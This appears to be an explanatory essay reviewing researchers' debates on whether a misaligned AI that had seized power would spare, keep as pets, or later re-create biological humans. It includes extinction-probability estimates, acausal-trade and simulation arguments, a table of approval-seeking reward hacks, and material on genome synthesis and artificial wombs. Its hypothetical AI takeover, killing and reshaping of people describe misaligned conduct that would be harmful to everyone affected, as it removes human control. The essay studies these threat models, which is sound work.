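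Competition can greatly increase how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. If several AIs were racing for the resources of space, a few days' delay would lose them almost nothing as a group, but an AI that delayed alone might lose most of its share to the others. For this reason, Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Soares doubts that such a conflict would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

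Impatience has a similar effect, because an AI that valued this month much more than all later months would not wait a month for anyone. An AI might also care slightly about humans and never act on it, just as people never get round to many of their faint wishes, such as learning the name of a tree they walk past every day.

In Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the likelihood of human extinction, assuming that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He also counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their considered wishes, or changes them so much without their informed consent that they become very different people. He defines "extinction" as everyone dying in this sense within 300 years of the takeover.

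He begins with deaths from industry:

1. There is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive doesn't suffice, because of competition, impatience or neglect.
3. The chance that a motive exists and suffices is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%.

He then adjusts this upwards. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to give humans over a thousandth of their resources. They also might not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

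Greenblatt also gives a 4% chance that the AIs cause extinction because they actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them. If industry doesn't kill everyone, he gives a further 5% chance that the takeover itself does, for example because the AIs release a disease to make sure of winning. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about another 25% to the expected deaths. Overall, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive.

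These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". The 85% figure affects the result most and has the least support, because he gives reasons an AI might care but doesn't discuss them in detail.

One commenter accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10–15%. He argued that if developers could train an AI to care about humans for their own sake, they would probably also have prevented the takeover. He expected that a failed attempt would produce an AI that fills its computers with crude imitations of people praising its work. Replacing the 85% with his figure lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient from about 70% to between 8% and 12%.

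A commenter on Soares's essay estimated that an AI that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and about a 33% chance of killing everyone, but later said both outcomes seemed notably less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies. They compare the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, which people do without claiming to be certain.

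Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so none of these estimates is based on similar past cases. Greenblatt and his commenter disagree partly about training and partly about whether anyone else would give an AI a reason to spare humans. The commenter gives only about a 1% chance that training would make an AI care about humans for their own sake, and a 5–10% chance that it would spare them for the sake of trade with aliens.

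### Caring about the wrong thing

Christiano and Greenblatt treat an AI's caring as a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a mistake. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first would spend a small part of the universe on a good life for humans, while the second might spend the same amount on something people would hate.

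Their simplest example is an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It works out the best possible day and has everybody relive it forever. They don't expect this to happen, but the example shows how much one omission could matter.

They also consider an AI that gives a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want". It might separate people so that they can't kill one another, then grant each person's wishes within an energy budget. All but the most cautious would ruin their minds or lives with badly chosen wishes. Or it might build a small world that satisfied people's spite and vengefulness as faithfully as their love. If it decided that human bodies took up too much matter, it could put digital copies of everyone in a simulation and leave them alone. The first copy to master the simulation could then rule the others until the stars went out. An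 AI's other goals could also outweigh its concern for people, much as most people's liking for chicken outweighs their mild concern for chickens.

A good reply to some of these examples is that humans can talk, so an AI that was trying to help them could notice that they hated the results and try something else. It wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to learn that people don't want to live through the same day forever. This reply only works if the AI cares what people think of its help, rather than about something else that involves them, such as how often they smile. The AI would also have to prefer listening to people's objections over altering people so that they stop objecting.

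Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, which sounds close to Christiano's view. But if the AI replaced people with a facsimile that suited its tastes, Soares would say it had killed them. Greenblatt would also count such changes as deaths if people hadn't agreed to them. But he thinks they are unlikely, and gives about an 8% chance that AIs would want to kill many people or alter them that drastically.

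A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that people who say AIs will care a little about humans rarely mention outcomes worse than death. The objection is fair for estimates that count only deaths, because an AI that kept everyone alive in misery would lower the death count. Greenblatt acknowledges such outcomes in a footnote but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Payment from elsewhere

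A superintelligence that did not care about humans might still spare them if someone else gave it an incentive. Greenblatt includes this possibility in his 85%. The incentive might come from aliens it met, or from beings it could never meet, through what philosophers call acausal trade.

Suppose that humans in some unreachable part of the universe have built a superintelligence that does what they want. They can't send a message here, but they can work out that an AI elsewhere probably wants paperclips and has humans at its mercy. They want those humans to live, so they decide to make some paperclips if an AI like that would spare its humans in return. The AI works out that somebody has probably made this decision, and it spares its humans to get the paperclips.

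The humans in that distant place could also simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that spare humans. An AI that had really won might then worry that it was in such a simulation. If sparing humans used a billionth of its resources and the reward was worth a millionth of them, the AI would gain on average by sparing them as long as the chance of being in a simulation was more than one in a thousand. With a larger reward, an even smaller chance would be enough.

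Soares objects that somebody has to provide the resources for all this. Beings with resources to spare could use them for countless other things, and he sees no reason why they should use them on us. Greenblatt's commenter adds that if AI kills the humans here, it will probably have killed them in most similar places too, leaving few survivors to make offers. Greenblatt answers that a tiny fraction of beings could provide enough resources, but he admits that the AI would have to find this sort of reasoning persuasive, and it isn't obvious that it would.

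Tests could also reward something other than mercy. Some purposes for a simulation are more plausible than others, and people who had nearly lost control of an AI would have an obvious reason to test for mercy. One commenter therefore went too far in saying that the AI should give no weight to any particular purpose because there might be endlessly many. But a superintelligence might be much better than us at telling whether it was in a simulation, and once it was sure that it wasn't, it would no longer have this incentive to show mercy.

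*Epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, gives a more ordinary reason for restraint. An AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and it might later discover that it wants the biosphere, which could take more resources to rebuild than to keep. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't apply to an AI that is confident it will never want living humans.

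### Living as pets

Even if slight caring were enough for an AI to keep people alive, the AI might not give them much else. Greenblatt's commenter describes an AI that loses one point of value for each person it kills. It gains ten points for each star humans get to use as they like and a thousand for each star it uses itself. This AI would give up to eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would give the survivors no stars because it values each one more when it uses the star itself.

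Even a very small share of the universe could be large in human terms. If a superintelligence could reach 10²⁰ stars, a billionth of them would be 100 billion, about as many as in a modest galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humans lost the rest. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in a comment on Soares's essay that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

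Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four bad outcomes. Humans might become extinct, or their numbers might stay drastically reduced for thousands of years. They might lose their autonomy, that is, their ability to make meaningful choices. Or they might lose only political control, with AIs governing them but leaving them largely free in their personal lives. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as having survived only in the last case.

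Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owners were kind.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. According to Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices without having to consider her interests, even if he never uses this power. A dog whose owner lets it run all over the house is still a pet, because the owner could shut the door at any time. People would be free under a superintelligence only if they could challenge its decisions and stop it when its reasons failed to convince them, but by definition they would be too weak to stop it.

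Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks humans would fail it with a superintelligence. Knowing that they lived only as long as it allowed, they would try to please it, as dogs do with their owners, and would find it hard to make plans without worrying how it would react.

Sparrow argues that people would depend on a superintelligence's wishes even if it were certain never to want to turn against them, because it would still be able to harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if it *couldn't* act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into it. If its developers did manage to fix its motives permanently, any mistake it made about what was good for people would become permanent too.

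Sparrow's standard is very demanding. His verdict would be the same whether the superintelligence interfered every day or not once in a million years, though most people would think that difference mattered a great deal. Someone who lived for centuries in good health, among friends, doing work she had chosen, might reasonably say that her master's unused power had done her little harm. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says it is better to be a happy pet than dead, and points out that many people today depend on others and still have valuable lives.

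Sparrow could agree with all of that, because he compares being a superintelligence's pet with never building one, not with dying. He concludes that people have a strong reason to stop any research that might lead to a superintelligence.

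## Whether it might create biological humans

A superintelligence that let the human species die out could still make humans a century or a million years later, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the people who died. The implications for anyone alive today depend on what it made and what it used to make it.

### Keeping, re-creating, growing and imitating

Suppose a dentist called Rosa is alive when a superintelligence takes over. It could keep her alive, or let her die and then rebuild her body and brain from a detailed scan. It could grow a new person from human cells, who might live in Rosa's old town and become a dentist. Or it could make an imitation of Rosa that had her voice and good humour but never got tired or disagreed with anyone.

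Only the first of these saves Rosa. The facsimile is somebody else, and so is the person grown from cells, just as an identical twin would be, even if the cells were Rosa's own. The rebuilt Rosa is a harder case, because she would remember Rosa's childhood and believe she was Rosa. But if the superintelligence built her while Rosa was still alive, the two women could meet, and Rosa would hardly agree to be killed because the other one would carry on. It is hard to see why waiting until Rosa was dead would turn the copy into her.

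Some philosophers think that survival requires only the right memories and personality, so on their view the rebuilding would bring Rosa back. Even if they are right, it would not bring back people whose brains nobody had scanned.

Ryan Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction after an AI takeover doesn't account for humans the AI might create later. In a footnote to his Redwood Research notes, he excludes simulated or newly created humans who have no real connection to people now living. If everyone died and the AI grew a million humans a thousand years later, he would still count that as extinction. This makes sense for a forecast of deaths, but the chance of humans existing in the distant future could therefore be higher than the chance of anyone surviving.

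A superintelligence that could make humans would also have less reason to keep the existing ones. If it thought it might want humans some day, it could store a few thousand frozen embryos and use the Earth for something else. Libraries often did something similar when they threw away old newspapers after microfilming them. *Epistle to the successor* advises keeping the biosphere in case it is wanted later, but this advice is less persuasive to an AI that could easily rebuild it.

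### Bodies or software

A superintelligence that wanted humans would have to decide whether those humans needed bodies. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take an amount between the two.

But he thinks keeping people alive would use up an AI's resources mainly by slowing its early expansion. A superintelligence that made humans after it had expanded would not have to slow down for them, so comparing the resources needed for bodies and emulations might give quite a different result.

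Energy use would then matter more. Even if each person needed a thousand times the power her body uses, or 100 kilowatts, emulating one brain in real time on the 2022 supercomputer Frontier would take about 200 times that amount at the lowest estimate Sotala cites, and two billion times at the highest.

Human bodies would be much more efficient than emulations run on the computers of 2022. A superintelligence could probably build far more efficient computers. If the low estimate is right, they would need to be only 200 times as efficient as those of 2022 to match a body. It could also send emulations by radio. If it cared only about human minds, it would probably choose emulations, unless Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can make them.

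A superintelligence would have a reason to choose bodies if its goal specified them, if someone paying it insisted on them, or if it wanted to learn something it could learn only from a body. The energy needed would not stop it, since a million people at 100 kilowatts each would use about one part in four million billion of the Sun's output. But as with sparing the Earth, needing so little energy would not in itself be a reason to do it.

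### Humans for an experiment

A superintelligence that wanted to study how evolved minds work might create some of these minds. For most experiments, emulations would be more convenient than biological humans, but the superintelligence would need to know that the emulations behaved like people. Car makers simulate thousands of crashes and still drive real cars into walls, partly to check the simulations. A superintelligence might likewise grow a few hundred humans, compare them with their emulations, and stop growing them once the two matched.

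For experiments on the body itself, such as studies of how hunger affects judgement or how pregnancy changes the brain, the superintelligence would need either bodies or a very good simulation of them. The people in these experiments would not have to live well or be kept alive afterwards.

A superintelligence might also run experiments that no ethics committee would allow. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a speculation by a writer named Kemp about how a group of infants would develop without any adult contact. Kemp suggested that the children might invent simple tools, form groups of up to 150 and perhaps become religious after the first deaths. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall expected them to develop abnormally and die out. A superintelligence that was curious about culture and indifferent to children could run the experiment to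 find out what would happen.

### Humans for sale

Yudkowsky and Soares describe another way humans might exist again. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes to every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens whose own superintelligence defends them, so the AI has to trade. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital humans for their own purposes.

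They call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity keeps living after such an AI, but they don't consider it a happy one. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also says it is plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

A commenter there asked why aliens should be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, and suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens, so some might want humans even if most didn't. For example, if the AI met 300 civilisations and each independently had a 1% chance of wanting humans, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one did. The 300 and the 1% are invented, and nobody knows whether an AI would meet any aliens.

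The aliens would also have to want humans in particular. In discussing whether trade with aliens could save the people now alive, Greenblatt's commenter pointed out that ordinary kindness isn't enough. Kind aliens might regret the loss of humanity but decide that creating a trillion other happy beings made up for it. Alien collectors or historians would be better trading partners, since they wouldn't accept a substitute.

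Even aliens who wanted to buy humans might want a record of them rather than bodies, because a record could travel at the speed of light, while shipping living people between stars would be slow and expensive. Aliens who insisted on bodies could buy the record and grow the humans themselves. The superintelligence would then make biological humans only if the buyers couldn't, or if they wanted to see a living human before paying.

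### A goal that half fits

An AI could also make humans, or something like them, because its training gave it a goal that only partly matched what its developers wanted. Suppose they reward it whenever people approve of its answers, and it comes to want approving human responses for their own sake. What it makes will depend on exactly what qualifies as a human response under that goal.

| What the AI wants | The cheapest way to get it |
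|---|---|
| Approving words | Text files full of praise |
| Approval from a human-like mind | Simple emulations that do nothing but approve |
| Approval from a living human body and brain | People grown and altered so that they always approve |
| Approval that ordinary people give freely | Ordinary people, in conditions they like |

Only the last two goals require biological bodies. The people in the third row would probably be facsimiles, since the AI would have changed anything about them that kept them from approving. The last goal would be much better for humans, although the AI could still choose which people to create and how to raise them.

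Training gives little reason to expect either of them. A person's approval reaches the AI as data, such as a rating or a message of thanks, so an AI that wanted only the data could earn the same rewards as one that wanted a satisfied, living person. On this reasoning, Greenblatt's commenter is right to expect the crude imitations of people praising an AI to be software rather than bodies.

### People raised at another star

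Humans could also ask a superintelligence to create biological humans. Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, propose sending frozen embryos to another star. A ship meant to ensure humanity's survival can take much longer than a scientific probe, which has to travel very fast if the scientists who launch it are to see the results within their careers. The ship could carry frozen adults instead, but cosmic rays might damage them on a long journey. Crowl and colleagues think solar sails, which sunlight pushes, could be good enough to launch the embryos once people know how to grow a baby outside the body.

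There would be no adults on board, so the craft's AI would have to build somewhere to live from local materials and then raise the first children to adulthood. Hein and Baxter call this kind of craft a "Founder" probe. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, suggests that a similar store of embryos could repopulate the Earth after human extinction.

On a mission like this, the AI would create biological humans because its instructions said so, so much depends on how those instructions are worded. *World ships* (2020) mentions sending humans in digital form as a more speculative option, and even the possibility that artificial general intelligence will replace humans as the main explorers and settlers of space. An AI ordered to "spread humanity" might decide that emulations were enough, but it could not if its orders were to raise healthy children from the frozen embryos on board.

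The orders matter only if the AI follows them. A superintelligence that did what people asked would presumably have let people on Earth live, so the mission would add to the number of humans instead of replacing those who had died. A misaligned one would probably use the ship for something else, unless training had made the mission one of its final goals. Edwards's store on Earth might outlast a pandemic or an asteroid impact, but a superintelligence that wanted no more humans could find it and switch off the freezers.

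Hein and Baxter also recall Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", in which an AI called Ilse carries embryos on a 10,000-year journey to Alpha Centauri. Her parts fail one by one until she forgets what she is carrying, and only a backup memory lets the mission continue. A superintelligence would presumably maintain itself better, but it would still have to want the same thing after 10,000 years.

### A genome and a cell

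Making a human begins with a genome, the full set of DNA instructions in a cell. *DNK više nije mistična knjiga života*, in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, gives its length as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four chemical "letters" and its partner, so it takes two bits to record, and a genome takes about 800 megabytes. Each person inherits two slightly different sets, one from each parent, and both would fit on a cheap memory stick.

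A superintelligence could therefore easily store everyone's genome. It could then grow new people with the same DNA as the dead, but these people wouldn't remember anything the dead had done. To re-create Rosa, it would also need a record of how her brain was wired.

People can already read genomes very well. Zhang Mengran (2026), writing on the Chinese site ScienceNet, reports that in August 2026 an international team published the first complete genome of an individual to include the chromosomes inherited from both parents. The Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003, cost the equivalent of about $5 billion, while a much more complete personal genome now costs about $5,000.

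Writing a genome from scratch is far harder. In 2025 the Wellcome Trust announced £10 million for SynHG, a British project whose researchers hope to build one synthetic human chromosome within five to ten years. That chromosome would hold about 2% of a person's DNA, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes* says building a whole human genome will probably take decades.

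The project's first result came out later that year. Earlier teams had assembled synthetic bacterial genomes inside microbes, but human chromosomes are too large for that. The SynHG researchers moved a human chromosome into a mouse stem cell, where they could work on it without interference from a second copy. Then they moved it into a human cell and removed that cell's spare copy. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Transplant of human chromosomes marks first step in genome synthesis project* reports that the chromosome survived undamaged. The researchers have not yet rewritten a human chromosome with synthetic DNA.

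AI can already propose new genomes, though not reliable ones. Semafor's *AI writes entire microbial genome* (2026) describes a model called Evo2 that received part of a microbe's genome and wrote a plausible version of the rest. The researchers didn't build the microbe, which probably wouldn't have lived.

Even a perfect DNA sequence would not be enough to create a human. Bug explains that a chromosome also has to copy itself, divide properly and switch its genes on and off at the right times. Chemical marks on the DNA help control this, which is how a nerve cell and a liver cell can use the same genome differently. The genome also needs a living cell to read it.

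A superintelligence could avoid nearly all of this work by keeping frozen embryos, or frozen eggs and sperm, which already contain working genomes in working cells. It would have to write human DNA only if it had only sequence data left, or wanted to change the genome. Hein and Baxter consider a compromise for distant colonies, in which a probe carries ordinary stem cells, receives up-to-date DNA sequences by radio, prints the DNA and puts it into the cells.

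### A womb

An embryo then needs somewhere to grow. Several teams are developing devices often called artificial wombs, which have so far supported only animals. El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026) describes the version made by Fetalife, a company in Barcelona. The fetus floats in a capsule of synthetic amniotic fluid, and an artificial placenta supplies oxygen and food through the umbilical cord, so the lungs can keep developing without breathing air.

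The Barcelona team has kept a sheep fetus alive in its device for 21 days. A team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has managed 28 days, about a fifth of a sheep's pregnancy, according to El Periódico's *La investigación fetal avanza en Barcelona* (2026). Gaia, a lamb from the Barcelona device, was healthy and developing normally at 13 months. Fetalife plans its first human trial for late 2028 or early 2029, with babies born between 22 and 26 weeks.

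These devices take over a pregnancy that is already more than half finished. Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* reports that the developers call their device a life-support system rather than a complete gestation. The most delicate step is moving the fetus from the womb to the device, because the umbilical cord begins to close when exposed to the outside environment.

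Extending the machine's 28 days of support would not be enough to produce a womb that works from conception. The machine connects to an umbilical cord, which a new embryo doesn't have. The embryo first has to attach itself to the lining of a womb and grow a placenta, so a complete artificial womb would also have to imitate that lining. According to Smithsonian Magazine, researchers don't intend these devices to replace a mother from conception to birth. But nothing suggests that a complete artificial womb is physically impossible, and a superintelligence could work on the problem indefinitely.

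### An upbringing

Someone would then have to raise the child. Crowl and colleagues thought that androids could act as parents if they had a body a child could touch, expert software and a good command of language. Hein and Baxter suspected in 2018 that this was optimistic. Chatbots can now hold long conversations, so language is no longer much of an obstacle, but nobody knows which parts of human company a child can do without.

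One missing part could be microbes. People depend on the microbes that live in and on their bodies, and babies may pick many of them up from other people. If there were no other people, the superintelligence would have to supply the microbes too.

Children can create some culture by themselves. In Nicaragua in the 1970s, a group of deaf children with no shared language developed a new sign language. But those children had adults to feed and protect them, so the case doesn't show that children could manage without adults. A superintelligence would at least have our books, films and songs to teach from, if it wanted the children it created to know about them.

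It would also decide what they believed. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to give such children particular values, such as religious or libertarian ones, and note that ordinary parents and teachers pass on values too. But ordinary children meet neighbours who disagree with their parents, while a child whose parents, teachers and neighbours were all the same superintelligence would have nobody else to ask. It could therefore shape what she wanted without altering her brain.

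A superintelligence might influence the children it created even if it tried not to. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, robots raise the first settlers at Alpha Centauri and give them whatever they need. Generations later, their descendants still treat all goods as free because no one has ever thought to restrict them. They are biologically human, but visitors from Earth find them hard to understand.

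### Restoring what was lost

A superintelligence might also come to regret the loss of humanity and want to undo it. This motive gives it the most natural reason to create biological humans rather than emulations, because if it missed the living species, an emulation wouldn't bring that back. Soares lists "alien restorations" among the exotic afterlives he finds at least plausible, though in that case aliens would do the restoring.

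What a superintelligence restored would depend on what it thought had been lost. If it wanted particular people back, it would need records of their brains. If it wanted the species back, embryos or genomes would be enough. If it wanted back only certain features of humans, it might stop at a facsimile that had those features.

People have already had a similar argument about an animal. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, but they didn't rebuild the whole genome. IBTimes UK's *Dire Wolf Revival Sparks Debate* explains that they made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells to produce features such as a broader head, stronger jaws and thick pale fur. They put the edited nuclei into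 dog eggs, and dogs carried the pups.

Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, says that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5% of their DNA, according to Scientific American. A wolf's genome has roughly 2.4 billion base pairs, so the remaining 0.5% is about 12 million base pairs, and twenty edits leave almost all of that difference in place.

UC Santa Cruz (2025) says the pups are not exact replicas but have many of the dire wolf's most distinctive traits. Genetic Literacy Project's *‘The dire wolf isn’t back’* (2026) reports that a group of leading experts on the dog family concluded Colossal had not resurrected the species. Colossal had appealed to International Union for Conservation of Nature guidelines that allow for a "proxy" of an extinct species. The biologist Jerry Coyne rejects this argument on his blog, Why Evolution Is True (2025), and calls the animals grey wolves with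 a few changes to their size and colour. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* quotes Shapiro herself telling New Scientist that they are "grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned".

By December 2026 Colossal had five of these animals, all from the cells of two male grey wolves. One of them, Khaleesi, looks female but has male chromosomes and no working ovaries, so she can't breed. UNIAN's *Scientists have created two genetically modified wolves* reports that the company's head of animal care thinks a healthy population should start with about 50 genetically varied founders. There are also no dire wolves left to show the pups how a dire wolf hunts or behaves in a pack, and editing 14 genes couldn't give them that knowledge.

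Colossal's animals are facsimiles in the sense used here. Colossal chose the traits it wanted and left the rest of the grey wolf unchanged. A superintelligence with no human DNA left to copy might similarly edit a chimpanzee until it stood upright, lost most of its hair and talked.

The comparison has limits, because Colossal had to work from damaged ancient DNA with today's tools. A superintelligence that had kept thousands of complete human genomes would not need those shortcuts and could grow people whom no biologist could tell from us. It would do so only if it cared about being that accurate. If it mainly remembered humans for their music, it might restore a species that sang beautifully and had no other interests, and no humans would be left to point out what was missing.
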